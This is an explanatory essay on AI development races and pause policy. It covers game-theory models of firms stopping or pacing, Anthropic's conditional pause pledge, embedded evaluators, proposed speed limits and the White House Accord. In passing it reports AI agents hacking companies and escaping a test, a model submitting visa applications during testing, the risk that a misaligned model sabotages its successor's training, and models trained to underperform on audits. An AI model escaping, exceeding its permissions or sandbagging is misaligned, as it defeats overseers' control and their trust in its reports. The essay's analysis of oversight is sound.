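*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm's confidence that its rival will follow if it stops. Two firms develop the same technology at the same speed, so they stay level until one of them stops, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the danger at any moment depends only on the *frontier*, the most advanced technology that either has built. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have. In effect, the disaster happens when the frontier reaches some unknown level, so it never happens if both firms stop below that level.

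If one firm has already stopped, another month of development would raise the other's future profits by some percentage but might cause a disaster that eliminates them. The other firm continues as long as the percentage gain is larger than the chance of disaster.

Suppose a firm always believes, wrongly, that its rival has frozen. Each month it expects the next month's work to put it ahead, and each month it finds its rival still alongside. It therefore overestimates the gain from continuing, but eventually the danger outweighs even this overestimate, and it stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never goes beyond this point, which can be called the ceiling. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see it stop. The rival then really does face a frozen competitor, so it has no reason to continue either. Each firm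 can end the race by stopping, and both prefer that to racing on.

The frontier also reaches at least the point at which a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never made any progress, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

The firms can stop at the same time only at the ceiling, because before then a firm that knows its rival is about to stop would gain by continuing a little longer.

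Here is one of their examples, with time measured in years. A firm that has spent x years on development, against a rival that has spent y, earns a yearly profit proportional to

e^(0.3x) × e^x/(e^x + e^y).

The second part is the firm's market share, which is 73% with a one-year lead. The danger after t years is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) per year, and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

When the firms are level, a firm that believes its rival is frozen expects its profits to grow at a rate of 0.3 a year from better technology and 0.5 from taking its rival's customers. The ceiling is where the danger reaches the sum of the two:

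0.2 × e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5 years.

If the firms move together, neither takes customers from the other, so their best joint stopping point is when the danger reaches only 0.3, after about one year. In the table, the value of never starting the race is set at 100 for each firm.

| Stopping point | Years | Chance of disaster by then | Value to each firm if both stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
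| Best for both together | 1.0 | 22% | 105 |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% | 101 |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% | 73 |

Fudenberg and Koh examine the case where one firm has the role of stopping first. With these numbers, both firms reach the ceiling, and each is worse off than if neither had started, even though they could see each other perfectly the whole time.

Without enforcement, a selfish firm that promises to pause if its rival pauses will keep its promise only at the ceiling, by which time most of the danger has passed or the disaster has happened. If the rival stops after a year, for example, the firm does best to break its promise and continue until about year 2.3, when it has 79% of the market. A profit-sharing rule could help. If each firm got half the market whatever its technology, the ceiling would fall to one year, the best joint stopping point.

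### When news of a stop arrives late

Real developers don't immediately see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues.

The paper switches to a simpler example, a race that is already past the ceiling. Profits rise at a rate of 0.5 a year with a firm's own progress and fall at 0.25 with its rival's. The danger is constant at a rate of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within any year of racing. Measured in years of current profit, an immediate stop by both firms is worth 10 to each, and racing forever is worth 1.2. If one firm stops and its rival never finds out, stopping is worth only 0.7 to the firm that stopped.

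If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, stopping alone is worse than racing, and each firm may race forever because it expects the other to. In this example, that can happen when the average delay exceeds 15 years, or 5 years if firms discount future profits at 30% instead of 10%. These thresholds are long because the race is so dangerous that stopping makes sense even if the rival takes years to follow. Even with longer delays, there is also an equilibrium where both firms stop.

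Faster news rules out endless racing, but then each firm would like the other to stop first. If the average delay is one month, stopping second is worth 9.6 years of profit and stopping first is worth 9.1, so each firm holds out, hoping to gain the extra half year. But every month that both hold out costs each about 0.6 years of profit, so neither should hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

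In this model, news can arrive late but can't be false, whereas Anthropic worries mainly about a developer that pretends to stop. A company that has really stopped will help inspectors because it wants its rivals to know, but one that is faking will show them an idle data centre and train its model somewhere else.

### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, though a sane AI company that thought the danger was negligible would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational.

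Firms can coordinate by agreeing to stop on the same date, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. The table gives the least trust each approach needs in the same example.

| Average delay of news | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

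When firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes easier, because a rational rival follows sooner. But an agreed date becomes harder to keep. A firm that doubts its rival can ignore the date, keep racing and stop only once it has confirmed that the rival stopped. It loses a lot by waiting if confirmation takes two years, but little if it takes a month. Both firms have this incentive to wait, so the agreement fails.

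With a two-year delay, there are three levels of trust:

- Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop immediately or may race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. If trust is 50%, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4%.

Better monitoring can therefore hurt before it helps. Suppose trust is a little over 8%. With a four-year delay, the firms can stop on an agreed date. With a delay of one or two years, they always race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. Even with a one-month delay, two rational firms could have up to a 38% chance of racing forever. If trust is below about 5%, no monitoring system is fast enough.

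These percentages are low only because the race in the example is so deadly, and companies that thought the danger was smaller would need more trust. The pattern matters more than the numbers, but it rests on strong assumptions. The two firms are identical and stay level until one stops, so neither has a lead to hide, and a firm that stops can't restart. In their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh allow for internal capabilities that rivals see only after a delay.

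### What the wording has to settle

Anthropic's statement has the form "we will if they will", which in the model amounts to a promise to stop second. If every developer makes the same promise, they can all race forever without breaking it. For a pause to start, the developers have to agree on a date or one of them has to stop first. The table suggests that they should agree on a date if inspections are slow, but that one company can risk stopping first and giving the others a short time to follow if inspections are fast.

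**"Verifiably"** needs a definition that covers how quickly developers would find out whether rivals have paused and how sure they could be. Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying compliance, a higher standard, and says even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and they use chips with many other uses. The company cites the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but says such verification systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations calls what Anthropic wants "an extremely complex process of AI arms control."

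Which developers count as "at or near the frontier" has to depend on how long the pause lasts. A developer four months behind can't take the lead during a three-month pause, but it can during a one-year pause. Freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a one-year pause would have to cover the companies that make them, including Chinese ones. Naming more developers in the promise makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but a developer just outside a narrower definition could overtake everyone who had paused.

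The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested that only the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for research on frontier AI. Everyone else could still use it. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down and was challenging those who say they do. He argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition. But a lab just behind could use the top model to move past it. The rule also fails the participation condition, because the leader would bear the whole burden and its rivals would get the benefit.

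Developers who promise to pause have to specify which activities will stop. Alaga and Schuett list training and fine-tuning, releasing similar models, providing access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. They are less sure about stopping the research itself. Whether research stops matters much more now than in 2023, because a company could stop training and still use its best unreleased model to design the next one during the pause.

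The definition also has to cover how the pause ends. Anthropic says that a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Its own pause would be temporary, while a stop in *Racing to Ruin* is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh expect that a threat to resume could persuade rivals to stop well before the ceiling, but could also keep a race going beyond it. The option to restart should also make going first less frightening, since a company that nobody follows would lose weeks rather than drop out for good.

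Finally, a pause may not end the danger. In the model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, but existing AI systems can also escape or be obtained by people who would misuse them. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a danger that continues at its current level after everyone stops. Stopping then prevents only further increases, so firms respond to how fast the danger is growing rather than how large it is. In the worked example, there would then be no ceiling. Firms that already face a high risk also have less future profit to protect, so they race longer. A pause agreement therefore has to include safeguards for existing systems, or it gives developers too little reason to stop.

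### Who gives anything away by promising

Almost any developer can make these promises at little risk, because the condition is so hard to meet. The leader with an 80% chance of winning loses 11 by accepting an equal split. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that the others will ever meet its conditions, promising to accept lowers its expected payoff by 0.22. Good publicity could easily be worth more than that. A laggard can promise for the same reason. When leaders and laggards all make the same promise, nobody can tell from it who is ahead.

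The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic was only preparing for its stock market listing. According to Outlook Business, he said the company wanted publicity for a pause it had no intention of making. Nobody can test this while the conditions for a pause remain unmet. Anthropic has said it will help build systems that let developers check on one another, and spending heavily on them would be better evidence of sincerity than the promise.

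Others object that Anthropic would benefit if the pause did happen. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls a pause "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since its revenue would continue while its competitors paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also keep their profits after they stop. With the market shares in the worked example, a leader half a year ahead would keep 62% of the market throughout the pause.

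The leader gives up little by making this promise, which is a good objection to treating it as a sacrifice but also a reason to expect the leader to keep it. Such a rule satisfies the participation condition exactly where an equal split fails. Laggards are harder to persuade, as in the Subversion world, and may want a share of the leader's profits in return.

A pause would also cost Anthropic more than the objection assumes. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to renting chips and servers and would still have to pay for them. Unless the pause covered everyone close behind, its revenue would also fall because customers would move to newer models, as they usually have.

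Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes another promise, which would reveal more. If Anthropic has a model that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The delay will last only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead". The leader behaves similarly in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, taking as much care as its lead allows.

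If Anthropic announced that it was acting on this promise, it would reveal to its rivals that it believed it was far ahead, and they might race harder. It therefore has a reason to delay quietly or to decide that its lead isn't significant. Since Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had ended a delay because it lost that lead or because it no longer wanted to wait.

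## Limits on pace when the newest models are hidden

Anthropic alone decides whether its lead is big enough for it to slow down. A limit on pace that covered every developer would take that decision away from any one company. But someone would have to find out how fast each company is moving, and the best evidence is in models that outsiders have never used.

### From a petition to a plan

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) started with 1,171 names in July 2026 and had 1,386 by September. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI research once AI does much of that research itself. They include people who run research at rival companies, among them Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because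 the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A public list of names is an easy way to build a little of the trust that the firms in *Racing to Ruin* need.

Amodei signed too, and on 12 September he published a plan. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models were so weak that studying them for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

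1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

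Altman replied that OpenAI had been discussing the same idea for weeks and would also let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Hassabis agreed as well, but President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that China's Global Times newspaper described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

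The executives agreed on less than it seemed. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would delay customers' access without slowing the race inside the labs. Rivals would also know less about what each company has.

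### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can complain about the redactions in public without revealing what they hide.

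Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage, and Anthropic was still talking to Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked. A White House task force has given all the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

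Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the stated aim is to narrow the gap between what the company knows and what its overseers know. None of the earlier cases addresses the truthful-reporting condition this way. A go-between depends on confidential reports and has to give developers a reason to be honest, while an evaluator with a company login can check directly.

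The weak point is that Anthropic and OpenAI control who evaluates them, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiner. Reuters reported that both labs had also sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice. The fear of leaks has some basis, though, because an evaluator who works inside two rival labs would know which is ahead, and neither lab knows that. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture to guard against such leaks, and that METR staff who work with the company on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

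### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Twelve days after Amodei's essay, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has paused can start again.

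A *safety threshold* represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the disaster rate stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above. A pause therefore ends the danger only once the threshold has caught up.

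Each firm's profit grows at rate α times its own speed and shrinks at rate β times its rival's speed, with α larger than β. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, the threshold moves at g = ½, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. We simplify this example by treating the danger as a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace, moving as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If both race, their profits grow at 1. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, so two level firms prefer it whenever λ is below 0.5.

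A firm whose rival will race whatever happens has a harder choice, because slowing down costs it ½ × 2 = 1 in growth. It slows alone only if λ is above 1. These two numbers divide the possibilities:

| Danger above the threshold | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5 | Race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
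| Above (1 − g)α, here 1 | Pace |

In the middle region, each firm paces as long as the other does, because any breach would make both race forever. With λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 116 if racing is worth 100.

Under the pacing strategies, the follower races until it has caught up. The leader may race for a while, but then it waits for the follower, either pausing or moving with the threshold. Once they are level, both firms pace together. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it races forever, because waiting is too dangerous and sacrifices too much growth.

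A leader on the threshold that earns 35% more than its rival gains only a little from this. Waiting and then pacing together is worth 107 to it, compared with 100 for racing, while the follower's prospects rise from 100 to 136. If the leader waits and the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets only about 98. With these numbers, a leader that earns more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival won't wait. So the model has the same problem with the participation condition as the equal split, because only a leader with a small lead will give it up for the sake of safety.

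Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less by pacing when the safe speed is close to full speed. If the danger is 0.3, the firms race at g = ½. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes possible, and at g = 0.9 only pacing lasts. Patience also helps, but only if the danger grows as the firms get further above the threshold, since patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. In that case, companies whose investors want quick returns would be harder to slow.

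The model takes g as given, although Amodei argues for pacing because companies can use the time to speed up safety research. It also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, which nobody does for real AI systems.

### Why a hidden model makes cheating pay

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm keeps its newest model inside the company for a fixed time, the *lag*, before releasing it. Until then, the model earns nothing and the rival can't see it.

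If a developer cheats by secretly speeding up, its rival finds out one lag later, when the first improved model is released. The rival then starts racing too, but its faster work also spends a lag inside the lab before reaching customers. During that second lag the cheater pulls ahead in the market, and the rival never closes the gap because neither can go faster than full speed. The permanent lead is (1 − g) times the lag.

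With the same numbers as before and λ = 0.9, the value of cheating depends on the lag like this:

| Lag | Keep pacing | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 116 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 116 | 115 |
| 0.61 | 116 | 116 |
| 1 | 116 | 119 |

The time units are arbitrary, but a firm racing against a paused rival would need about 0.61 units to more than triple its profits. At that lag, the cheater does no worse than by pacing, although it accepts a 42% chance of disaster before its rival's faster models reach the market.

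The longest lag that a pacing deal can survive depends on the danger. It is 0.61 when λ is 0.9, 0.27 when λ is 0.75, and only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. If λ is below 0.5, the firms would not pace however open they were, and if it is 1 or more, they can pace however long the lag. Evaluators therefore help most when λ is between 0.5 and 1, where firms take the danger seriously but not enough to slow down alone. If a METR employee reported a burst of secret progress the day it began, the lag would effectively be zero and cheating would be worth 100 instead of 119. Musk's suggestion to keep capabilities from the public would lengthen the lag, unless evaluators could see them.

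The model's assumption that a hidden AI system is harmless until its release is plainly wrong for current AI, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. If unreleased systems can cause the disaster, a developer that cheats faces the danger before it earns anything extra, which should make cheating less tempting. But its rivals would be in danger without knowing it.

### Four ways to slow the US frontier

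The models leave "speed" abstract, but a law has to define it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulators. The group recommends starting with the crudest and moving towards the better ones, which are harder to run.

The crudest limit is a temporary pause. Regulators could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile data for later and make existing models cheaper to run.

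The next option sets minimum shares of a company's computing power. For example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with access to the company would check what the chips were doing and make sure that no "customer" was generating training data and selling it back to the company.

A regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, and companies would be tempted to pass off the second as the first. The safety share rule would therefore require them to publish whatever they do with the computing power set aside for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to improve its models would bear the whole expense and share the results with every competitor, so it would gain little by lying about its purpose. The drawback is that companies may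 keep their most advanced methods out of their safety work, which would make that work less relevant.

A fixed limit on the share of computing power used for research also weakens as computing power grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a model in which a lab at full speed spends half of its computing power on research, and quadrupling the chips used for research doubles its pace. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety work to help capabilities about as much as another 5% would, leaving the lab with the equivalent of 10%. Its pace would fall to about 45% of full speed. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after about 14 months the lab would be back at its old pace for any given level of capability. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share, which is partly why the AI Futures Project wants regular tests of the companies' internal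 models.

The alternative to minimum shares is an age limit, under which companies could use AI in their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit would hardly constrain them while AI contributes little to research, but would matter a great deal once AI does most of it, so people who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development have little reason to object. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would need to know when each model finished training and recognise which of its activities count as AI research.

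The last option limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would cap the average estimate at, say, 1% a month. Unlike the other limits, this one would let a company move faster if it made its models safer. Three companies that each used the full allowance for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous next to the one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour that American regulators allow for a catastrophic aircraft failure. It thinks even 1% might be very hard to achieve.

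### Rivals abroad and a shrinking window

A purely American limit leaves Chinese developers free to race. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of Chinese progress comes from copying them. Gan models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries. That contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

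Gan's results complicate the ranking of the four options. The AI Futures Project prefers limits that slow the last and most dangerous stage. In Gan's calibration, with the follower racing, the age limit and the risk cap lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that somebody does. They slow the leader when AI is already very powerful, so a less careful follower can catch up at that stage. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly. The disagreement is about whether the country behind would be so much less careful, and Gan assumes that its safety knowledge grows half as fast.

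The remedy for both is an agreement between the two countries, but hidden models are a problem there too. If both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time the leader has to do this the response window. The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because the leader's best model stays the same while both countries keep building data centres, so the follower could catch up faster once it restarted.

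Monitoring costs money, and each country will pay at most what it gains by cooperating. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. Restraint is therefore worth 1.5 more than racing. To deter cheating, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A shorter window requires more frequent inspections for the same 32%:

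| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most that each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, when the window is just under seven months, no level of monitoring is both strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough to accept. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if inspection cost twice as much, the agreement could never have started. If both sides verifiably did the same safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's own plan for a deal between the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

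Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement on these terms from the first day. This is worrying for the leading American companies, which seem to be at most months apart, although they could rely on courts and embedded evaluators that two hostile countries don't have.

Gan invented the payoffs and says that no evidence guides some of them. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting, because the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The follower therefore gains nothing by cheating if only the finish counts. A successful agreement may also just postpone the danger.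 A 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% if they race to 7%, but only if the first country to finish can somehow make the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the chance is 79%.

### Speed limits in Anthropic's plan and in Congress

On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into principles for a law. Besides embedded evaluators, he wants risk assessments, outside testing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that a company must meet before it goes further. The last is very close to Fudenberg and Koh's threshold. The speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

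This is an age limit like the AI Futures Project's, but much shorter. Even if training took no time, a nine-month wait would allow little more than one round of self-improvement a year. A 90-day wait would allow four and a 60-day wait six. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. That would allow 26 rounds a year. The company is asking for a longer wait for everybody than it will accept alone, as the participation condition would predict.

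Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Unlike a promise to pause if others do, this delay sets the company back now. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway, but METR's staff may be able to.

None of the main bills in Congress is law. Of the three that Hashim and colleagues compared in early December, only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, so developers could not choose their own examiners. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the race lasts in Gan's scenario.

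Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That emergency power would not have limited the ordinary pace of development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

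### How much each limit relies on the developer's word

| Limit on | What an auditor has to see | What the developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How much there is and what it is running | Training disguised as work for customers, or stockpiled data |
| Age of models used in research | When training ended and which model did which work | Research that it labels as something else |
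| Capability | Test results for the best internal model | A model that it never hands over, or one trained to underperform |
| Risk | All of these, plus safeguards and emergency plans | Evidence that would change the assessors' judgement |

Limits on computing power rely least on what the developer says. A company's total computing power is hard to conceal, and an auditor with access can check how the company divides it. Enforcing these limits doesn't require knowing how good the hidden model is. Enforcing a capability limit requires finding that model and measuring its full ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to fail. These methods don't help if the company has another model that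 the auditors don't know about.

Risk estimates depend most on the company itself, because its staff know best where the safeguards fail. Companies would also pressure the assessors to give low numbers, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. A rule that gives every company the same percentages would be much harder to abuse.

Minimum shares or an age limit would slow every company but keep them in roughly the same order, because the leader's nine-month-old model is still better than its rival's. A cap on capability would hold the leader in place while the others caught up. So leaders have a selfish reason to prefer minimum shares or an age limit, which are also the easiest limits to check, and companies that are behind have a reason to resist them. Minimum shares would be hardest on a company with few customers, which might have to leave most of its chips idle.

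The AI Futures Project proposes trying the simpler limits now, on a small scale, and training auditors before anyone needs a risk cap. It suggests starting with 5 to 20% of computing power for published safety research. How much time there is to practise is uncertain. The group's own members give median estimates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates coding.

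## The White House Accord and the people outside it

The agreement that America's leading AI developers have signed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no limit on the pace of AI development. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei published his plan. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to other developers. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general.

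### One page, four layers

The accord fits on a single page. Under it, companies that train or deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking or entering systems it has no business in.
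2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The text leaves open whether the four layers might become law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, and the new ones are part of the same tradition, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility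 Accord* (2026).

The accord doesn't require companies to slow down, share the prize or publish what the auditors find. Even a developer that is far ahead gives up nothing by signing, so the accord meets the participation condition for both leaders and laggards. Several executives who were at the White House still didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

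On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman whom Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites. The group had formally adopted its charter by the middle of October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies, with SpaceX now standing in for its subsidiary xAI, and they agreed on the first dates:

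| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates is also odd, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply. Each company will also write those standards itself. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects more generally in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies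 remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### Why three labs go faster than any of them wants

Gan applied a model of three identical labs to the accord in November 2026. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable. In the 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe, capability research takes 50%. The 69-month common rule would allow 0.06%, and the labs would still finish because their computing power keeps growing. The chance of catastrophe under the rule would be 5.8%, or 4.1% if every lab also had to spend 25% on safety.

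In Gan's calibration, finishing one month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. Receiving the payoff sooner accounts for 0.25 points of this. The other 2.5 come from better odds of winning the prize, since a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 and the prize is half of everything at stake. The lab would give up the month only if the delay made the race safe enough to outweigh that gain. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, the total danger has to fall by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before it will wait.

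Under a common rule, all three labs arrive a month later. Because nobody's odds change and the rule counts all of the danger, a cut of 0.25% is enough. (The percentages are of cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's danger. A total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.) The table shows what happens when Gan removes one cause at a time.

| | Cut in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
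|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the danger it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, because the labs draw lots for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the blame depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, while removing it second accounts for only 39% of that gap. Neither cause alone produces anything close to the full race, because when developers count only a third of the danger, the pull of the prize also triples.

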